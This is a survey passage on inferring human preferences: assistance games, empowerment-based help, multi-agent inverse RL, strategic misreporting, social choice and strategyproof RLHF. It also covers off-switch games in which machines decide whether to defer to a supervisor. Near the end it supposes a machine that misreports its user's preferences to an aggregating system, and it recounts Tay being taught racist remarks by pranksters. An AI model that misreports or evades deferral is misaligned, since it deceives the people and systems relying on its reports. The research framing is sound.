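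Other work concerns the machine's beliefs about what the user wants. Designers cannot list every goal a user might have, such as a grocery order that avoids a rare allergen. *Open-Universe Assistance Games* (2025) represents goals as sentences in ordinary language, which the machine can add or revise during the conversation. The machine can therefore consider a goal the designers omitted, provided it generates the right sentence. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) trains language models to imitate the predictions of an optimal Bayesian model, which could help them infer a user's preferences from a series of choices.

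### Helping without inferring the reward

A machine may also be able to help without working out what the person wants. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains it to increase the person's empowerment, which is how much the person's actions influence what happens later. Empowerment is measured as the mutual information I(a; s⁺) between the person's present action a and a future state s⁺, or how much knowing the action helps to predict that state. If the cupboard contains only coffee, the person's choice makes no difference and empowerment is 0. If the machine sets out both coffee and tea, and people choose each half the time, empowerment is 1 bit, even if the machine doesn't know who prefers which.

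More empowerment guarantees more reward on average only under strong assumptions. The person must be noisily rational and able to reach every state eventually, the machine must look far enough ahead, and the possible goals must be spread evenly over all states. Real goals are not spread evenly; for example, hardly anyone wants a flooded kitchen. Empowerment also depends on how people actually behave. For someone who always chooses coffee, it is 0 whether or not there is tea, so the machine is not rewarded for keeping tea available. The method did well in grid worlds and a cooking video game, but the experiments did not include real people.

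*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) found that empowerment closely tracks how well language models do their tasks, but it measured the models' own empowerment, not that of the people they help. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to a coding assistant. Their program cuts a piece of existing code at a random point and finds the longest continuation whose probability under a language model stays above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.8 and the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4, the first three have a combined probability of 0.85 and all four have 0.34, so the program keeps three. The assistant learns to write only this predictable part and then stop, leaving the next real decision to the programmer.

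In a study with 18 programmers, 78% said they would prefer this assistant to an untrained model limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. It made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and people accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2%. They also deleted less of the code they had accepted. The tasks were short programming puzzles, and the study did not include an assistant that infers goals or asks questions. Ellis and colleagues point out that questions interrupt people, which is one reason to prefer a method that doesn't ask any. But an assistant that stops at every real decision cannot make any of those decisions for the person, as a machine could if it had learned that they like coffee.

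Helping one person can reduce someone else's control. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a bystander in grid worlds where a machine was helping a user. The bystander lost influence over what happened in 27% to 96% of the worlds, depending on the machine's objective and abilities.

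## Several people and several machines

In an assistance game, the person and the machine share a reward, so the person has little reason to mislead the machine. But people who share a road, a market or a machine usually want different things. Each person's actions then depend on what they expect others to do, which makes their preferences harder to infer. If a machine learns from several people in order to serve them all, each may gain by misstating what they want.

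### Behaviour in equilibrium

Suppose Ann drives to work on a long back road because she expects the main road to be full. A machine that ignored the other drivers would infer that she likes back roads. To avoid such mistakes, researchers usually assume that the people they observe are in equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing their policy while the others keep theirs. In a correlated equilibrium, the players may also follow a shared signal, such as a traffic light, and no player can gain by ignoring it while the others obey.

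Inverse game theory works backwards from an equilibrium to the rewards that would explain it. Applied to games that unfold over many steps, the same problem is called multi-agent IRL. Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how little one equilibrium can reveal. In their example, two hunters each go after a stag or a hare. The table gives three versions of the game, with Ann's reward first and Ben's second:

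| Choices | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt the stag | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Ann stag, Ben hare | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Ann hare, Ben stag | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Both hunt hares | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Suppose a machine sees them both hunt the stag every day. This is an equilibrium in all three games, because neither hunter could do better by switching alone. The test compares only Ann's reward in the first row with her reward in the third, and Ben's reward in the first row with his in the second, so it places no limit on what either gets when both hunt hares.

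The difference matters when circumstances change. If Ben hurts his leg and can hunt only hares, Ann should also hunt hares in game 1, but in games 2 and 3 she should keep hunting the stag. A machine that had seen only the stag hunts could not determine which advice to give.

Games also add an ambiguity, because two equilibria of the same game can have different values, whereas all of a single person's optimal policies have the same value. In game 1, it is also an equilibrium for both hunters to hunt hares, but they get 1 each instead of 3. In game 3, it is an equilibrium for Ann to hunt the stag while Ben hunts a hare. If the true game were game 1 but a machine inferred game 3 and advised them to do this, both would get nothing.

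### Finding rewards that fit

Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, found a way to predict behaviour in games without first settling on one set of rewards. They use regret, which is how much a player could gain on average by changing their choices while the others keep theirs. In game 1, if Ann hunts the stag and Ben hunts a hare, Ann's regret is 1 and Ben's is 3.

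Their method looks for predictions whose regret is no greater than that of the observed behaviour, whatever weights the players put on the features of each outcome. Many predictions pass this test, so the method picks the one with the greatest entropy, as Ziebart and colleagues had done for single drivers. It can also predict behaviour in a new game with the same features, provided that preferences that gave the players little regret in the old game also give them little regret in the new one.

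Finding rewards that explain an equilibrium can be easier than finding an equilibrium from known rewards. If 20 drivers each have three possible routes, there are about 3.5 billion combinations, and each driver could value every one differently. In *Inverse Game Theory*, Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016) study games in which a few numbers determine all these values. For example, if the delay on each road depends only on how many drivers use it, a network of ten roads needs at most 200 numbers.

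The requirement that no driver can gain by switching is then a list of linear inequalities in these numbers, much like Ng and Russell's inequalities for one person. The observed choices supply all the probabilities, so an ordinary optimisation program can solve for the rewards in polynomial time. Starting from the rewards requires finding every player's probabilities at once, and computer scientists believe no efficient method can do this for Nash equilibria in general, even with two players. Observations from days when some roads are closed add inequalities and narrow the range of possible rewards.

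Kuleshov and Schrijvers also proved that the problem becomes NP-hard if the machine must work out the game's structure too, such as which players affect one another. An efficient method for finding rewards that fit may not find the right ones. For example, rewards of zero fit any equilibrium, so Kuleshov and Schrijvers exclude them by requiring each player's numbers to add up to 1.

Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, estimate the whole set of rewards that fit the players' behavior, leaving the choice among them for later. They prove that even this can be impossible if the players are in an exact equilibrium. Suppose one driver always takes the free road, and another takes the toll road once in a million trips. The first driver must like the free road at least as much as the toll road, but the second must like them equally,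 because in an exact equilibrium people mix only between options that are equally good for them. A record of a thousand trips would probably look the same for both drivers, although the two sets of possible rewards are very different.

The problem is solvable if every action a player ever uses has at least some minimum probability. It is also solvable if the machine allows for players who are only close to equilibrium, although it needs more data the closer they are. In *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026) handle noisy data by choosing the rewards under which the players could have gained least in total by changing their choices one at a time. In a simulated market of competing firms, their method stayed accurate with noisy and inconsistent data, while an older method gave degenerate estimates.

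### What noisy play reveals

A person's mistakes can show how strongly they prefer one option to another, both when they act alone and when they play a game with others. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player is noisily rational and expects the others to be too. With β = 1, game 1 has only one such equilibrium, in which each hunter hunts the stag 94% of the time. Freihaut and Ramponi use this kind of equilibrium because it removes the question of which equilibrium the players are in. That works only if there is enough noise. With β = 5, game 1 has another equilibrium, in which both hunters nearly always hunt hares.

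Let x be what Ann gains by choosing the stag over a hare when Ben hunts the stag, and y what she gains by choosing a hare over the stag when Ben hunts hares. If she chooses the stag 94% of the time, and so does Ben, then

0.94x − 0.06y = 2.76

where 2.76 is the logarithm of the odds that she chooses the stag. The true values, x = 3 and y = 1, satisfy this equation. In game 2 the left side would be only 1.94, and in game 3 it would be 0.54, so the machine can rule out both. But x = 2.87 and y = −1 also satisfy it, and in that case Ann should stay with the stag when Ben can hunt only hares. The machine still doesn't know what to advise her.

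Freihaut and Ramponi show that a machine generally can't identify two players' rewards from their policies alone and needs more information about the game. Each player's reward depends on what both players do, but a player's policy gives information only about that reward averaged over what the other might do.

*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for inferring rewards from players' choices in zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If the players have m and n actions, their choice probabilities provide m + n − 2 equations. With three actions each, there are four equations for a table of nine rewards. The machine can then find the rewards only if they depend on at most four unknown weights and the players' behaviour makes enough of the equations independent.

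The machine also needs to know either β, which measures how rational the players are, or the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves behaviour unchanged. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) infers both β and the rewards, but it has to fix the overall size of the rewards first.

A machine can learn more about what someone wants by watching them in different groups, just as it can by watching them in different environments. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) proves that observing each person in two sufficiently different groups can identify their rewards up to a constant if they care only about themselves. If they also care about what others get, some ambiguity can remain. A machine that takes part can also create different situations itself. In a maze example from *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative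 Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022), the machine unlocks different doors and observes where the person goes.

Recent applied work makes limited claims about the rewards it recovers. *MA-UITD* (2026), a method for studying social behaviour from recordings, looks for rewards that make the observed actions more likely than the alternatives, and does not claim that these are the true rewards.

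### When people misstate what they want

The people in these examples were not trying to influence the observer. They have a reason to do so if the machine will act on what it learns. Suppose a machine has to choose between options A and B for Ann and Ben, and it picks the one with the larger total:

| | Ann | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 10 |

If both report honestly, the machine picks B. If Ann reports 0 for B, B's total falls to 5 and the machine picks A. Ann gains 1 and Ben loses 2. Ben can exaggerate too. If reports may run from 0 to 10, Ann can report 10 for A and 0 for B, and Ben can report the reverse. The totals are then equal, and the machine has learned only which option each of them prefers.

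With two options, the machine could ask each person which one they prefer and take a majority vote. Nobody can gain by voting against their favourite. But a vote doesn't measure how strongly people feel, and strength of feeling was the reason for choosing B. The vote here also ends in a tie.

With more options, even this remedy fails. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if at least three outcomes are possible, people may have any preferences, and the rule involves no chance, then honesty is always everyone's best policy only under a dictatorship, in which one fixed person gets their favourite. Under any other rule, somebody will sometimes do better by lying, as when a voter abandons a hopeless favourite for a second choice who might win. Gibbard later extended the theorem to rules that involve chance, showing that honesty is always best only under random mixtures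 of rules that let one person choose from a menu and rules that allow only two outcomes.

### Demonstrations that have consequences

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang, Russell and colleagues, 2020) extended the assistance game to a machine with several principals, the people it acts for. Each principal has their own reward function, and the machine tries to maximise a combination of these functions, such as their sum. The principals share an interest in teaching the machine only to the extent that they want the same things.

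Showing the machine what to do is no safer than telling it. Suppose Ann wants a shared office at 20 degrees and Ben wants it at 24. Each sets the thermostat for a day, and the machine then keeps the average, as a feature-matching method would. If both are honest, it chooses 22 degrees. If Ben sets 28 on his day, the average is 24, exactly what he wants. In general, with N people, someone can get their way by demonstrating

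N × (the feature totals they want) − (the sum of everyone else's feature totals)

or coming as close to this as they can. The researchers tested such an attack on maximum-entropy IRL in a small grid world with two people. When the two wanted similar things, honesty was best for the second person. When they wanted different things, the second person did better with a misleading demonstration. In a follow-up with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) showed that a program can compute a misleading demonstration quickly, so difficulty of calculation does not protect the machine.

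The office example leaves out that Ben has to sit in the room at 28 degrees, which may keep him honest. Fickinger and colleagues built a game around this. The principals take turns choosing among several options, knowing what reward each will give them. The machine sees their choices but not their rewards, and afterwards it makes a choice that affects them all. To mislead the machine, a principal has to choose an option that is worse for themselves.

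Suppose Ann's favourite option is worth 6 to her, the next best is worth 5, and no option is worth less than 0. She loses at least 1 with each misleading choice. If the machine acts only once, she can gain at most 6 by influencing it, so she would lose more than she could gain by misleading it more than six times. If she makes more than 60 choices, at least 90% of them will therefore be honest.

For some rules, that is enough to make the machine's information fully reliable. Suppose the machine treats each person's most frequent choice as their vote and picks the option with the most votes. To cast a false vote, Ann would have to choose something other than her favourite at least half the time. If she makes more than 12 choices, she would lose more by doing this than she could gain. The rule is then safe from manipulation, even though it has no dictator and allows more than two outcomes.

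This doesn't contradict Gibbard's theorem, which covers reports that have no consequences of their own. But people have little reason to be honest with a machine that learns briefly and then acts for years. If the machine goes on to act 1,000 times, the possible gain is 1,000 times as large, and Ann would have to make more than 12,000 choices for the same guarantee. Even with a single machine action, she would have to make more than 1,200 if her second choice were worth 5.99, because each false choice would then lose her only 0.01.

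A small loss of reward can still deter some lies. Suppose three people vote on three options, a three-way tie is broken at random, and each person's rewards add up to 1. Ann values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. One of the others votes for her second choice and the other votes for her third. If Ann votes for her favourite, the tie is worth a third to her on average. If she votes for her second choice, it wins and she gets 0.4, so she gains about 0.07 by lying. But if she votes by taking an option, and this matters to her as much as the machine's choice does, lying loses her 0.1, which is more than she gains. The follow-up paper shows that voting this way reduces the share of possible preferences for which lying can help from a third to a ninth.

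The same paper discusses Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations. In less than a day, pranksters who lost nothing by writing racist messages had taught it to make racist remarks. The researchers argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where an offensive message has consequences for its author.

Even honest choices may not show the machine what is best for the group. Suppose three options are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to Ann, and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to Ben. The middle option has the largest total, 0.8, but if Ann and Ben always take their favourite, neither ever chooses it. Fickinger and colleagues proved that in such cases the machine's losses keep growing however long it watches. With one perfectly rational person, it can learn the best option at once.

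Their remedy gives people a reason to reveal more. The machine carries out a person's choice only if that person has not picked the option before, so each person picks their favorite first and then works down their list. In the worst case, the best possible total is still larger than the machine's average total by a factor that grows roughly as √(M log M), where M is the number of options.

### Adding up preferences

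A well-known justification for adding up rewards is a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955. If a group's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two outcomes whenever all its members are, then the group must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights.

Behaviour does not determine the weights either. If every number in Ann's column were three times as large, she would make the same choices, at least if she makes no mistakes. But A would then total 21 and B 20, so the machine would pick A. One common solution is to make each person's rewards add up to 1, which favours B, with 1.08 against 0.92. Another is to give everyone's worst option 0 and their best option 1, which makes A and B equal. All of these are judgments about how to compare people, and no observation of Ann or Ben can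 show which one is right.

Noisy choices show how strong a person's preferences are only relative to the noise in that person's own choices, so they don't provide a common scale for comparing people. A machine that assumes everyone's choices are equally noisy (β = 1) will infer larger rewards for people who answer consistently, and will give those people more weight when it adds everyone's rewards together.

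A designer can also limit how unequal the result is. The machine could choose the option that gives the worst-off person the most, which is B, since Ben gets 3 from A and nobody gets less than 5 from B. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to maximise the total while limiting how much worse off any person or group can be than under a random choice between the options. A random choice between A and B is worth 4 to Ben and 5.5 to Ann. If nobody may get more than 0.5 less than this, the machine can't pick A, which gives Ben 1 less, but it can pick B.

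Voting rules avoid comparing the sizes of people's utilities. In 2024, Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued that AI developers should draw on social choice theory, the study of voting and other ways to reach collective decisions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites their work for concepts such as ranking rules, protection of minorities and treatment of strategic reports. The survey notes that developers who train one reward model on pooled answers from an unrepresentative group of contractors are already using a rule for combining preferences, even if nobody chose it.

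That rule resembles the Borda count, in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) explains that the rule gives the people who compare answers a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose three people rank the answers A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. The scores are 6 for A, 7 for B and 2 for C, so B wins. If two of A's supporters falsely rank B last, the scores become 6, 5 and 4, and A wins.

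One proposed defence is to choose the option that beats every other in a majority vote, if there is one. Here that is A, so its supporters would not need to lie. But the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that such rules can be manipulated in other cases.

### Feedback that resists manipulation

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied what happens when the people who compare answers want to influence the model. They proved that existing methods designed for people with diverse preferences, including one that maximises the reward of the worst-off group, give people reasons to lie. In the worst case, one dishonest person can make the trained policy almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In their example, this person gains a large influence over the policy by overstating a preference about a feature that matters to nobody.

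They also found that preventing all such lies can greatly harm the group. With k people, any method under which honesty is always best achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total in the worst case, however much data it has. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that such a method must either follow one person, whom everyone else may disagree with, or choose between only two outcomes, which may both be nearly worthless.

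Their own method avoids this by allowing a little dishonesty. It estimates each person's feature weights separately and takes the median for each feature. Suppose five people give the length of an answer weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The average and the median are both 3. If the fifth person claims a weight of 105, the average rises to 23, but the median is still 3. That person can change the median only by claiming a weight below 3, which moves it further from their real weight of 5.

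The method also plans for the least favourable weights consistent with the data. The remaining gain from lying shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons each person makes, so four times as many comparisons halve it. Under further assumptions, the policy approaches the best one as the numbers of people and comparisons grow. The 1/k limit does not apply because the researchers assume that the machine can adjust each feature independently. That assumption fails if, for example, longer answers are always more accurate.

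Wojtowicz and colleagues ask which rules would be safe if people reported their preferences directly, so that the machine didn't have to estimate them. Under one such rule, the machine takes a separate vote on each question it will face. Each question has only two answers, and a person's welfare is the sum of what they get from each question, so nobody gains by exaggerating or by voting against their real view. A majority with a slight preference can still outvote a minority that cares a great deal, as in the example of the students and the Pell Grant.

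Another safe rule, called random dictatorship, is to pick one person at random and do what they want. People do best by reporting honestly, because a person's report matters only if that person is picked. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that one model can reproduce the average effect of this rule, so developers don't have to train a separate model for each person. But the rule can miss good compromises. In the example where Ann and Ben each value the middle option at 0.4, the rule always leads to one of the extremes, which has a total value of 0.6 instead of the middle option's 0.8.

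All these rules assume that people have preferences to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often make up an answer on the spot or understand the same question differently, especially when the question concerns values. They measured how inconsistent people's answers were in two datasets. When they removed the most inconsistent people, the majority's view of what was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. A rule that rewards honesty does not fix such answers, because the people giving them are not lying.

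### Machines that serve different people

If Ann and Ben each have their own machine, their conflict may continue between the machines. Suppose the machines report Ann's and Ben's preferences to a system that picks the option with the larger total. Ann's machine has learned that she values A at 6 and B at 5. If it maximizes only her reward, it has the same incentive she did to report 0 for B. It might also misreport more often than she would, because it can work out when a false report would increase her reward.

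When several people each have their own machines, the instructions they give depend on one another. *Interacting Principal-Agent Games* (2026) studies several principals who each set rules for their own agents. In one example, if the second principal's rule is to choose action C whatever its agent reports, the first principal does best to choose A or B depending on the report. But once the first principal does that, the second would also do better to choose between A and B.

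Machines that share a supervisor are easier to analyse. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, extended the off-switch game to two machines and one person. Each machine can take one of two actions itself or ask the person to choose for it. In one example, which could represent two factory machines that each have to process steel or copper, everyone shares the same reward, but the machines do not know which of two cases they are in:

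| First machine, second machine | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Steel, steel | 3 | 3 |
| Steel, copper | 4 | 1 |
| Copper, steel | 1 | 4 |
| Copper, copper | 2 | 2 |

Suppose the two cases are equally likely. If neither machine can ask, their best choice is to process steel, for a reward of 3. If both ask, the person can choose the best combination, worth 4. Now suppose the person decides well with probability p and otherwise picks the worst available option, worth 1. If both machines ask, they get 1 + 3p on average. If one processes steel without asking while the other asks, they get 2 + 1.5p. Asking is therefore better for both when p is above two thirds. As in the original off-switch game, the machines defer if they are uncertain enough and the person is reliable enough.

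The results are less intuitive when the machines' interests may conflict, so that each one's best action depends on what the other does. Dable-Heath and colleagues found cases in which a machine becomes more willing to ask the person as the person becomes less rational. This finding depends on the questionable assumption that when the person decides well, each machine gets the best reward available to it. In the conflict they study, no single outcome is best for both machines. Future work could check whether the effect persists when the person has to favour one of them.

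The researchers also consider a machine that defends a computer network against an attacker. Its operators want it to ask before it does anything drastic, such as disrupting critical equipment to remove an intruder. The main results of the one-machine game still hold if the person shares the defender's aims and sees what the attacker has done. The researchers expect the machine to defer less when there are more attackers and more possible actions, because it then learns less from the person's answer. They also note that a machine that asked about every action would no longer be autonomous.

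These models have only one supervisor. If Ann supervised one machine and Ben the other, both machines could defer perfectly and still be in conflict, because Ann would tell hers to insist on A and Ben would tell his to insist on B. To reach a decision, the machines would need a rule for combining the two people's preferences, and Ann and Ben would again have reasons to misstate what they prefer.
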